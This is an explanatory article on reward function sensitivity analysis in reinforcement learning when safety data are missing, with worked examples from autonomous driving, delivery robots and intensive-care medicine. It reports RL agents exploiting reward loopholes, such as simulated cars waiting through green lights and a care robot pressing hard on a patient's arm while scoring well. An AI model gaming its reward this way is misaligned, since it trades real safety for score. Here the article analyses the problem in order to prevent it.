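# Reward function sensitivity analysis when ground-truth safety data are missing

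## What reward weights do and which safety data can be missing

Reward function sensitivity analysis is the study of how much a learned policy depends on the numbers its designers wrote into its reward function. A policy is the rule, usually learned, that picks an action in each situation, such as how hard a car brakes, which drug a patient gets next, or whether a delivery robot waits for a pedestrian. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that produces such rules, an algorithm assigns a numerical reward to each step and adjusts the policy to increase the total. The steps can come from live operation, a simulator or old records. Most tasks have several results that people care about, and designers combine them into one reward by giving each a weight. The weights determine how much safety the finished policy gives up for speed, comfort or cost.

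Designers often lack good evidence for the reward weights. They may not know how often a given policy would hurt someone, and they may disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one injury. So they vary the weights over the range they could defend and see whether the best policy changes. If the same policy is best across the whole range, the missing evidence matters little for that choice. If the best policy changes within the range, the choice depends on a number that nobody has established. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that this work should be a primary analysis, not a minor check. In Zhao's view, when small changes to the reward give qualitatively different policies, the study has found a problem with its specification and has not identified the best policy.

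### Policies, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. In an invented example, a delivery robot travels along a city pavement. At each step, its state covers its position and speed, the pedestrians around it and the distance left to go. It takes an action, such as braking or turning. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the move from state s to state s′ by action a. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Designers can often arrange this by including relevant history in the state, such as a pedestrian's last few positions, but this is harder in medicine. In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) worked with trial records of schizophrenia treatment and had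 to assume that clinicians could supply summaries of a patient's history that predict as well as the full record.

Formally, a policy π gives a probability to each action in each state. One run of the policy yields a series of rewards, and their sum is the return:

G = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1 the return G is a plain sum, which is common for tasks with a definite end. Chance affects every run, so designers compare policies by the expected return J(π), the average of G over all possible runs. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest J. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, stress that different definitions of J typically rank the same policies differently, and that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure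 it optimises.

The discount factor γ usually gets too little scrutiny, though it can shift the balance between speed and safety much as a reward weight does. With γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps ahead counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. For a robot that takes ten steps a second, that collision is 50 seconds away. Anyone who varies the weights should at least report γ. Knox and colleagues treat a missing discount factor or step length in a published reward function as a warning sign.

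### The weighted sum

With k outcomes, the reward at each step is typically

r = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₖ·rₖ

where rᵢ scores outcome i and wᵢ is its weight. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the expected return splits in the same way:

J(π) = w₁·J₁(π) + w₂·J₂(π) + … + wₖ·Jₖ(π)

Jᵢ(π) is the average return policy π would get if outcome i were the only term in the reward. The objective therefore depends on a policy only through k numbers, and two policies with the same k numbers tie under every set of weights, however differently they behave. For example, one robot might keep a moderate distance from every pedestrian, while another stays far from most people and passes very close to a few. If their average clearance and throughput match, no choice of weights can separate them. Only adding a new outcome to the sum, such as the number of very close passes, could do so.

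Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies every policy's J by c, so the order of the policies doesn't change. Only the ratios between the weights affect that order. For example, a driving reward that subtracts 1 point per minute of delay and 10,000 points per injury has the same best policy as one that subtracts 0.0001 and 1, because in both, one injury counts as much as 10,000 minutes of delay.

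Multiplying all the reward weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it can change the policy that training produces. Many algorithms have settings that depend on the size of the rewards, such as a learning rate or a bonus for random exploration. A designer can't learn anything about the trade-off from a change caused by these settings. Adding a constant to every step's reward does no harm when all runs have the same length, but when the policy can affect how long a run lasts, a positive constant rewards it for prolonging the run.

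The weights also depend on the units. Changing the unit of delay from minutes to seconds makes the delay score sixty times larger, so its weight must be sixty times smaller to keep the objective the same. "Equal weights" therefore has a definite meaning only once the scales are fixed.

Because only the ratios between weights matter, k weights have only k − 1 free parameters, and it is convenient to scale them to sum to 1, as Lizotte and colleagues do. With two rewards, the weighted sum is then (1 − δ)·r₀ + δ·r₁, and varying δ from 0 to 1 covers every possible trade-off.

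The delivery robot fits the same form. Suppose its designers have scored four policies from 0 to 1 on throughput (how much the robot delivers) and clearance (how much room it leaves pedestrians), where higher is better. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Throughput | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Stop-and-go | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weight on clearance is w and the weight on throughput is 1 − w, so a policy's score is

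(1 − w)·throughput + w·clearance

The reward counts only deliveries at w = 0 and only clearance at w = 1. At w = 0.25, a gain of 0.1 in clearance is worth a loss of about 0.033 in throughput. The designers do not know which w is right, and this starts to matter at a breakpoint, a weight at which the best policy changes.

With any w below 1, a large enough gain in throughput will outweigh a loss of clearance. Zhao therefore advises against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, since optimisation can trade them away. It is hard to tell from the weights alone how much safety a reward function will give up for other gains. One way to find out is to compute an indifference point, the level of risk at which the reward function rates acting and not acting as equally good.

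### How often harm happens and how much it matters

"No safety data" can mean that there is no evidence of how often a harm occurs under a policy (the frequency gap) or no settled answer to how much that harm matters relative to other outcomes (the value gap). Enough observation can close the frequency gap but not the value gap, because a log of collisions and delivery times doesn't show how much delay is acceptable to prevent a collision.

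Lizotte and colleagues describe two policies for choosing schizophrenia drugs. One minimises expected symptoms and tends to choose aggressive drugs with worse side effects. The other minimises side effects and chooses milder drugs that work less well. A complete record of every patient's symptoms and side effects would not settle which policy to use, because the question of what to optimise, they write, "cannot be answered by the data alone". One could ask each patient, but Lizotte and colleagues note that accurate answers are hard to get and take time. They add that a single stated preference doesn't show how close the patient is to the point where a slightly different preference would lead to a different drug.

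Driving involves more outcomes and more stakeholders. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The stakeholders include passengers, manufacturers, cyclists, residents and regulators, and the weight each deserves may vary by region. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a reward function fits these stakeholders' interests and found none. They report anecdotally that designers train a policy, watch it, and judge by eye.

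The value gap is only partly a matter of judgement. Facts can narrow the range of defensible weights, including how long injuries last, what people pay to avoid a risk, and how they answer preference queries (questions asking which of two outcomes is better). Somebody still has to decide whose answers count and how to combine them when they conflict.

A harm's contribution to the score is its frequency times its weight, so changing the weight can make up for some errors in the frequency. Suppose a simulator understates collisions threefold for every policy. Tripling the collision weight restores the correct ranking exactly, so a designer who has already tried a wide range of weights has covered that error too. This fails if the simulator understates collisions more for some policies than for others, which seems fairly likely because a fast policy gets into more of the close encounters that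 are hard to simulate.

### Why the frequencies are so often missing

If harms were common, the frequency gap would hardly exist. Serious ones are rare, and rare events take a great deal of exposure to count. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how much for self-driving cars. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, the test has to be so long that a car with rate F would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time:

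(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small F the logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F, so n ≈ 3/F. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) gives the federal estimate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02, which raises the distance to about 294 million miles.

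That is the lenient case, because it assumes no deaths during the test. One death raises the factor from 3 to about 4.7. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths and about 8.8 billion miles, and a test of about 5 billion miles has only a 50% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers. Injuries take far fewer miles to assess. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, just under 4 million miles without an injury is enough. A designer can therefore have solid data on minor harms and almost none on deaths, which ought to carry the largest weight.

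Some of these miles now exist. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. This is strong evidence, and for injuries it closes much of the frequency gap. But Waymo could collect it only because the cars were already carrying passengers, and it uses a separate process to decide whether each software release is ready before deploying it. The company also says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

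Even Waymo's record pools miles from many software releases, which is sensible for measuring the effect of the service but less helpful for estimating the crash rate of the version about to ship. The comparison also covers only surface streets. In November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, so an injury count would have missed them.

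Each new set of weights can yield a new policy, which starts with no driving record. Comparing deaths under ten such policies using only driving data would take at least 2.75 billion miles, almost all of them driven by policies that nobody ends up using.

### Scores, actions and outcomes

A policy can be "sensitive to the weight" in its score, its actions, or its outcomes, and one can change without the others.

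The score changes most easily and is the least informative to the designer. Raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the Fast robot's score from 0.78 to 0.72, though the robot drives exactly as before. Scores computed under different weights are therefore not comparable, and a return that falls as the safety weight rises does not show whether anyone is safer.

Actions change only if the designers retrain the policy, or choose another one, under the new weight. Many such changes are harmless, such as the robot passing a lamp post on the left instead of the right. Others are small but have serious consequences. Two policies might agree in 99.9% of states and differ only in how late they brake when a child steps off the kerb, and that could account for most of the difference in injuries. High agreement between policies is therefore little reassurance about safety unless one knows where they disagree.

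People care about outcomes, which are also the data most affected by the frequency gap. The robot's designers can measure clearance continuously, but they have no count of pedestrians hurt under each policy. They therefore use clearance as a surrogate safety measure, a frequent and measurable quantity that stands in for a rare harm. They have to assume how well clearance tracks injuries, because changing w cannot test it. Medicine has a similar problem. Zhao warns that a policy's high score on historical records is not evidence that it will improve care, because the score is an estimate that depends on stated assumptions and leaves out, among other things, what clinicians do once they receive the recommendations.

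## Choosing candidate objectives and checking the trades they accept

Varying the weights tests only the objectives that the designers wrote down. If the delivery robot's reward leaves out the people who step into the road to let it pass, no value of w will account for them. The work therefore starts before any training, with a set of candidate objectives, each a complete reward function that the designers could defend. They can then work out on paper how much gain in the other terms would offset a collision under each one. This takes almost no effort, yet designers of published driving rewards seem mostly to have skipped it.

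### From objectives to measurable outcomes

People who describe what a robot should do usually mix ends with means. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, separate them by asking why each requirement matters, then why each answer matters. In their driving example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction are both ways to save time, avoiding tolls saves money, and driving safely and smoothly reduces collisions and passenger discomfort. For the delivery robot, the goals behind "keep your distance" and "don't block the dropped kerb" would probably be fewer injuries, less fear and less delay for pedestrians.

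Each of these objectives needs at least one measurable outcome. Trip time and cost are easy to measure. For collisions, Shi and Knox give the example of peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), but this stand-in can easily mislead. An emergency stop that prevents a crash has a high peak, so a heavy penalty on peaks could favour a gentler stop that hits the lorry ahead. Shi and Knox suggest using several stand-ins, chosen so that a policy can score well on all of them only by behaving roughly as intended. If no stand-in exists, they break the objective into more concrete parts. If the outcome cannot be observed during training, they use something that causes it, as the robot's designers do when they measure clearance in place of injuries.

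*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked at the safety standards for road vehicles, including ISO 26262, and found no definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward function.

If a list of outcomes omits something, the reward function gives it no weight. A list can also count the same thing twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills, both of which include the damage to the car. Double counting is a particular problem in sensitivity analysis because a designer who lowers the collision weight leaves the repair-bill penalty unchanged, so the total weight on damage changes less than the designer thinks.

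Shi and Knox prune this list using the causal links between outcomes. They draw the candidate outcomes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and give each outcome a measurement cost. A selection covers an outcome if it includes that outcome, or if the outcome has causes in the graph and the selection covers all of them. They then look for the lowest-cost selection that covers every outcome people care about. They prove that this is the same as finding the lowest-cost set of points that blocks every path from a root cause to an outcome people care about, a problem that standard network algorithms solve quickly.

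Suppose, for the robot, that speed and clearance cause collisions, and that collisions cause injuries and insurance claims. Measuring speed costs 1 unit, clearance 1, collisions 20, claims 5 and injuries 50. The designers want to cover injuries and claims. Measuring both directly costs 55, measuring collisions instead costs 20, and measuring speed and clearance covers both for 2.

This result depends on the graph being accurate. If wet leaves also cause collisions and nobody included them, the algorithm will still report full coverage. Even when an outcome is covered, a weighted sum may value it incorrectly. Passing someone quickly at three metres is harmless, and passing slowly at thirty centimetres may be too, but passing quickly at thirty centimetres is dangerous. Separate penalties for speed and closeness cannot express that, so the designers would need a term that combines the two. Shi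 and Knox offer proofs but no experiments, so we don't yet know how well designers can draw such graphs for a real task.

### Keeping shaping terms apart

A reward based on speed and clearance instead of injuries depends more on behaviour and less on results. Going further in this direction leads to shaping terms, which reward behaviour thought to help learning. Knox and colleagues advise designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. The driving rewards they reviewed included terms that rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

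Trading one real outcome for another can improve a trip, as when a slightly slower trip saves a lot of fuel and the weights are right. Giving up part of a real outcome to collect more of a shaping reward makes the trip worse.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars in a driving simulator on Roach, a popular reward that adds up terms for speed, position and heading, and some cars learned to wait at green lights. Roach rewards a car for having the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in that simulator stay red for a long time, so a car could collect easy reward by sitting through the short green phase and waiting for the next red. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

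Jaeger and colleagues also compared Roach with a much simpler reward based on the share of the route completed. With a batch size of 256 (the number of simulated steps used for each policy update), Roach scored 34 out of 100 for driving and the simpler reward scored 21. With a batch size of 1,024, Roach's score fell to 2 and the simpler reward's rose to 38. A designer who had tested only the smaller batch would have wrongly concluded that Roach was the better reward.

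Some reward terms are hard to classify as outcomes or shaping. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists speed penalties among the safety terms. If the designers care only about crashes, a speed penalty is shaping, but if they also care about obeying the law, breaking the limit is itself an outcome. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends writing the outcome reward first, keeping any shaping in a separate function, and plotting both totals during training. If the shaped total climbs while the outcome total stalls, the agent is probably collecting shaping rewards without improving on the outcomes. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, and designers who need shaping should prefer those.

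This separation also determines which weights go into the analysis. People can reasonably disagree about how much delay is worth an injury, so the analysis should cover a range of values for that weight. Nobody has a considered view on how many injuries good lane-keeping is worth, so a designer should vary a shaping weight like that one only to confirm that the outcomes do not change.

### A defensible range for each weight

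The designers then set a lower and an upper limit on each outcome weight and give a reason for both. One way to find these limits is to ask the people involved what they would give up. In the robot's score, a gain of 0.1 in clearance is worth a loss of 0.1 × w/(1 − w) in throughput. Suppose the operator would give up at most 0.025 of throughput for that gain, which implies w = 0.2, while a group representing blind pedestrians would give up 0.1, which implies w = 0.5. The designers should use at least the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 in the rest of the analysis, because using only the midpoint, 0.35, would hide the disagreement and match neither side's answer.

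Another way to set the weights is to express every outcome in a currency, as Knox and colleagues suggest, so that the terms can be added without further weighting. For deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020. If passengers value an hour at $20, an invented figure, one death weighs as much as 580,000 hours of delay. At $40 an hour, it weighs as much as 290,000. The range for the ratio then comes from uncertainty about ordinary quantities, such as the value of an hour, which people can debate more productively than a bare weight.

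A separate interval for each weight can allow combinations nobody would accept, such as the lowest weight on injuries with the highest weight on punctuality. Shi and Knox instead keep the region of all weight combinations consistent with the comparisons people have made so far in answer to preference queries.

Some researchers randomise reward weights to create a varied population of simulated drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each driver a collision coefficient drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with a fixed reward of 0.25 for each waypoint. A coefficient near 0 barely penalises crashing, which is useful for simulating traffic but indefensible as the objective of a real car. Copying such a range into a sensitivity analysis would make almost any policy look fragile.

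### Restricting the candidates to what past data can check

In medicine, designers can't train a policy by trial and error on patients, and often they have only records of what clinicians did. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, use such records to decide which reward functions to consider. They train a policy for a given set of reward weights and admit the weights only if the policy passes two tests.

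The consistency test compares scores. The learned policy's score, V, has to be close to the score that the clinicians' own decisions earn under the same reward, V(clin):

V(clin)/(1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ V(clin)/(1 − ε)

The designer chooses ε. If the scores are positive, ε = 0.9 allows anything from about 0.53 to 10 times the clinicians' score, which is a loose and lopsided limit. The test also compares only scores, so a policy could pass it while treating patients quite differently than the clinicians do.

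The evaluability test checks whether the records can support an estimate of the policy's value. Prasad and colleagues use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would do from records of other people's decisions. It weights each recorded case by how likely the new policy is to make the recorded decisions, relative to how likely the clinicians were to make them. When the policy often does things that clinicians rarely did, a few cases get nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes very uncertain. Prasad and colleagues compute a statistical lower bound on the value and require it to be at least (1 − Δ) times the estimate, where Δ is another threshold the designer picks.

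They applied both tests to deciding when to take intensive-care patients off a ventilator, using 6,883 hospital admissions. The reward had three penalties: for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for having to put the breathing tube back in, and for abnormal vital signs while off the machine. They began with a reward that penalised only long ventilation. Its policy had an effective sample size of 2.0, so the estimate of its performance was about as precise as one from two equally relevant patient records. Their algorithm then found the nearest admissible reward, with weights of 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05 on the three penalties. This raised the effective sample size to 13.3, which is still very low for a decision about breathing support.

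The restriction rules out any reward whose policy scores very differently from past practice, even where past practice was wrong. Prasad and colleagues say that clinicians tend to be too cautious about taking patients off ventilators, which lengthens stays and raises costs. The admissible weights clustered on the vital-signs penalty, which favours that caution. Prasad and colleagues present this as a way to reveal the bias, and it does, but a designer who simply picked a reward from the set would reproduce it.

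It also rules out policies that rely on treatments few patients received, even if those treatments are good. In a toy problem where an agent moves around a map, a tight enough threshold eliminated every reward except the one that had generated the data.

A reward can pass both tests and still not be sensible. One of the adjusted ventilator rewards put a weight of −0.06 on the penalty for reinserting the tube, which turns the penalty into a small reward for a failed attempt to remove it. That is hard to defend clinically.

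Designers who use this method should therefore list the defensible rewards separately from the admissible ones. If they vary the weights only inside the admissible set, the resulting policies will tend to look alike because the filter has already removed many of those that differ. That similarity is weak evidence about whether the weights matter. The write-up should include the defensible rewards that the data can't evaluate, since they show where new evidence would help most. Prasad and colleagues expect progress in steps, with each cautious deployment adding records that widen what the next round can evaluate.

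### Eight checks on a reward function

Before training, designers can test each candidate reward against a list of common faults. Knox and colleagues drew up eight such checks. Failing any of the first five shows a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last three is a warning. They applied the checks to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They found 19 papers, studied 10 closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, and could calculate the return of whole trips for 9 of those.

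| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of behaving | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping |
| Preference ordering | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people do | None of 9 was stricter than a drunk teenager's crash rate |
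| Loopholes | A learned policy earns more by behaving badly | One mild case, a racing car that hugged the centre of the track |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something people care about | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms count the same thing | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted the reward until the agent did well | All 8 who described their process |
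| Incomplete description | Reward, discount factor, step length or stopping rule missing | 9 of 10 |

These papers appeared before 2022, so the counts describe the field's history and not its present state.

The preference-ordering check is the quickest. The designer picks two trips, A and B, such that everyone with a stake agrees that B is better, and adds up the rewards for each. The return G should agree:

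A is worse than B exactly when G(A) < G(B)

A single case where the reward ranks an outcome above one that people prefer proves that the reward is flawed, and the flaw is serious if people's preference is strong. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. For example, suppose a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 point for crashing. It finishes with 3 points, while the parked car has 0. A reward from 2019 that Knox describes in the lecture subtracts 10 points for a collision and adds 0.5 for overtaking, so twenty overtakes offset one crash.

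In a useful test pair, each option is better on a different outcome. Comparing the delivery robot's Medium policy with Stop-and-go would reveal nothing about w, because Medium is better on both outcomes and so ranks higher at every weight. Observed misbehaviour is a good source of pairs. The designer takes a recorded trip, changes it as little as possible to remove the bad part, and compares the two returns. If the original scores higher, the reward contains a loophole. Applying this test to a car that sits through a green light would have exposed the fault in Roach. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea to a set of trips, with a coefficient for how closely a reward's ranking matches a stakeholder's.

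Two driving rewards from 2025 still rank a trip with a crash above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues' simple reward gives up to 100 points for completing the route, and a collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. A car that crashes halfway gets about +49, while a parked car gets 0. A car that crashes at 99% of the route gets about 98, so a crash loses fewer points the closer the car is to its destination, which is odd if the aim is to protect people. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision, and lets the car continue afterwards, so one collision followed by an arrival scores +0.25.

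Both are defensible because they rank a clean trip highest, and neither was written to decide whether a car should go out at all. Cornelisse and colleagues were building simulated traffic for testing other vehicles, and their agents reached 99.81% of their goals in 10,000 unseen scenes, with a 0.44% collision rate. The ordering matters once a policy can refuse a trip or someone uses its score as evidence that it is fit for the road.

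### Indifference points and kilometres per crash

To rank the crash below the parked car, a reward only needs a penalty larger than the points earned on the way. It may still accept far too many crashes. The indifference-point check asks how likely a successful trip must be before the reward rates setting out as highly as staying parked. If p is that probability,

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

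and solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

Take a 10 km trip with a return of +10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. Then p = 100/110 = 0.909, so the reward breaks even when one trip in eleven ends in a crash. Distance is easier to judge than a probability. At the break-even point the car completes p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crashing car covers half a trip before it hits something, so

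kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Here p/(1 − p) is 10, so the result is 10.5 × 10 = 105 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 110 km is worth deploying.

The same calculation can also find the crash penalty needed for a target crash rate. To accept no more than one crash per million kilometres on the same trip, p/(1 − p) has to be 99,999.5, which with a bonus of 10 requires a crash penalty of about 1,000,000. A penalty of 100 is ten times the bonus but still too small by a factor of ten thousand.

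The break-even distance between crashes depends on whether the reward is given per trip or per kilometre. With a fixed bonus and a fixed penalty per trip, the same numbers make one crash every 10.5 km acceptable on 1 km trips, so the car may crash ten times as often per kilometre on short errands. If the reward gives r points per kilometre and subtracts P points for a crash, the break-even distance is P/r whatever the length of the trip, because the points earned before the crash cancel the extra half trip. A designer who wants the same standard of safety on every trip should probably reward distance.

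Human crash rates provide a rough target. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. On the 10 km trip, those rates correspond to penalties of about 800,000 and 25,000. They differ by a factor of 32 because of where people drive and which crashes are counted. These penalties give a reasonable first range for the crash weight, though a designer who expects a driverless car to crash less often than human drivers would raise the upper limit.

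The simple version's weakness is that it treats all crashes alike, but the same formula works for each level of severity. The federal estimate for early 2026 is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, or about one per 158 million km. Matching that rate on the 10 km trip requires a penalty of about 158 million for a death.

The break-even distance does not predict how often a policy will crash. A policy trained with the 105 km reward may crash much less often than that distance suggests, because it can avoid most crashes with little loss of reward. The penalty starts to matter when avoiding crashes means giving up more reward, such as by slowing down at every blind corner. The penalty for one crash equals the reward for ten completed trips, so a good optimiser will accept an extra crash if it gains more than ten trips.

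Under the strictest reward in the survey, a driver who crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would still have been acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimated the teenager's crash rate by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37, the factor by which an earlier study estimated that drink-driving raises the risk. They exempted one of the nine rewards from comparison with real roads because it came from a racing game. The estimates are rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

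### Whether large penalties stop learning

Small penalties are practical because an untrained policy crashes constantly. With a penalty of 1,000,000, its best option is to stay parked, so it never learns to drive. Jaeger and colleagues kept their penalty at 1 point so that the agent would not be worse off for starting to drive early in training.

Knox and colleagues anticipated this objection and answer that the right penalty for a crash doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives, whereas the largest penalty that still allows learning does. A designer who sets the weight low enough for a beginner to learn is basing it on a training difficulty rather than on how bad a collision is. Knox and colleagues propose choosing the true weight first, then starting training with a much lower one and raising it in stages to the true value as the policy improves. The low early weights act as temporary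 shaping, and the last stage optimises the real objective. Another option is to start from a policy that already drives competently.

In principle this answers the objection, but Knox and colleagues did not demonstrate it. They leave it to future work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the checks. Very large, rare penalties are also hard for learning algorithms to handle, and some software clips each reward to a narrow band to keep training stable. Knox and colleagues warn about a reward of +1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the software clips everything to between −1 and +1, the collision penalty shrinks to 1 point, and on a 10 km trip the reward accepts a crash every 15 km. Designers should therefore run the indifference calculation on the numbers the algorithm actually receives.

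Staged weights also make candidate objectives harder to compare. If one candidate reaches its final weight slowly and another quickly, their policies may differ because of the schedule. It seems safest to use the same stages for every candidate and treat only the final policies as results.

### Tuning by trial and error

Most weights in the survey came from trial and error. All eight designers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the trained agent satisfied them. The practice extends beyond driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

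Booth and colleagues then tested the effects of tuning rewards by trial and error in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, using different learning algorithms and settings, and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across set-ups. For example, a reward that did well with a discount factor of 0.8 could do badly with 0.99. Tuning by trial and error can therefore produce a reward that works well only with the algorithm and settings used during tuning.

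Experts made the same mistake. Of 30 practitioners who designed a reward for this task, 68% overfitted it to their chosen algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy failed to do the task. Many scored each situation by how desirable it looked and forgot that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. When the food is fifteen steps from the water, an agent gets more total reward by staying beside the water and never eating.

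Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune shaping terms this way because those terms belong to the training method, and they may revise the reward when they learn something new about what they want by watching a policy. Otherwise, a tuned weight mostly reflects what helped one algorithm learn. It is weak evidence of how much a collision matters, so it is a poor centre for the range of weights designers test.

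Language models now do much of this tuning by writing reward code, training a policy, reading the results and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems and finds diminishing returns from further rounds, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. In a small study, two of its researchers also rated the resulting behaviour by eye. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots, 9 earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The same policy did badly on the benchmark's separate score for what patients prefer, so comparing the two scores would have revealed the problem.

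## Measuring the difference between two rewards without training a policy

A designer who has checked the candidate objectives may still have dozens left, and training a policy for each one takes a lot of compute. Some may be the same objective written in different ways, which several published distances between reward functions can detect before training. These distances identify exact duplicates well, but a small distance between two rewards that are not equivalent is weak evidence that their policies will be equally safe, especially if the data contain few accidents.

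### Rewards that look different and act the same

Doubling every reward leaves the order of policies unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus that cancels out over a run. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

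Suppose the delivery robot has only three states: the depot, a street corner and the customer's door, where the run ends. It can go by the corner or cut straight through a crowded alley. Reaching the door earns 10 points, but the alley route loses 3 for close passes. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the corner route and 10 − 3 = 7 for the alley route. We then add shaping with potentials of 2 for the depot, 5 for the corner and 0 for the door.

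| Move | Original reward | Shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to corner | 0 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| Corner to door | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Depot to door by the alley | 7 | −2 | 5 |

The corner route now returns 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 and the alley returns 5. Both returns fell by 2, the depot's potential, so the corner route still returns 2 more than the alley.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a run of T steps, the shaping adds up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The policy can't affect the first state, and in an endless run with γ below 1, the other term shrinks to zero. If runs can end, the designer should set the potential of every final state to zero, because otherwise the shaping rewards some endings more than others.

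An ordinary bonus does not cancel. If the robot earned 4.5 extra points each time it reached the corner, its best plan would be to walk back and forth between the depot and the corner forever, for a return of about 23.7, compared with 13.5 for making the delivery.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment's transition probabilities. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, restate this result and its converse, that for any other kind of added bonus, there is a reward and an environment where the bonus replaces all the best policies with different ones. They call two rewards equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus potential-based shaping.

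Two rewards can also be equivalent in one environment only. Suppose that at a certain crossing the robot makes a pedestrian jump aside one time in ten. A 10-point penalty each time this happens averages the same as a 1-point penalty for every crossing, so the two rewards rank all policies alike. If pedestrians on the real street jump aside two times in ten, the first penalty averages 2 points per crossing and the second is still 1. In a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and this kind of redistribution of reward between possible next states (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*).

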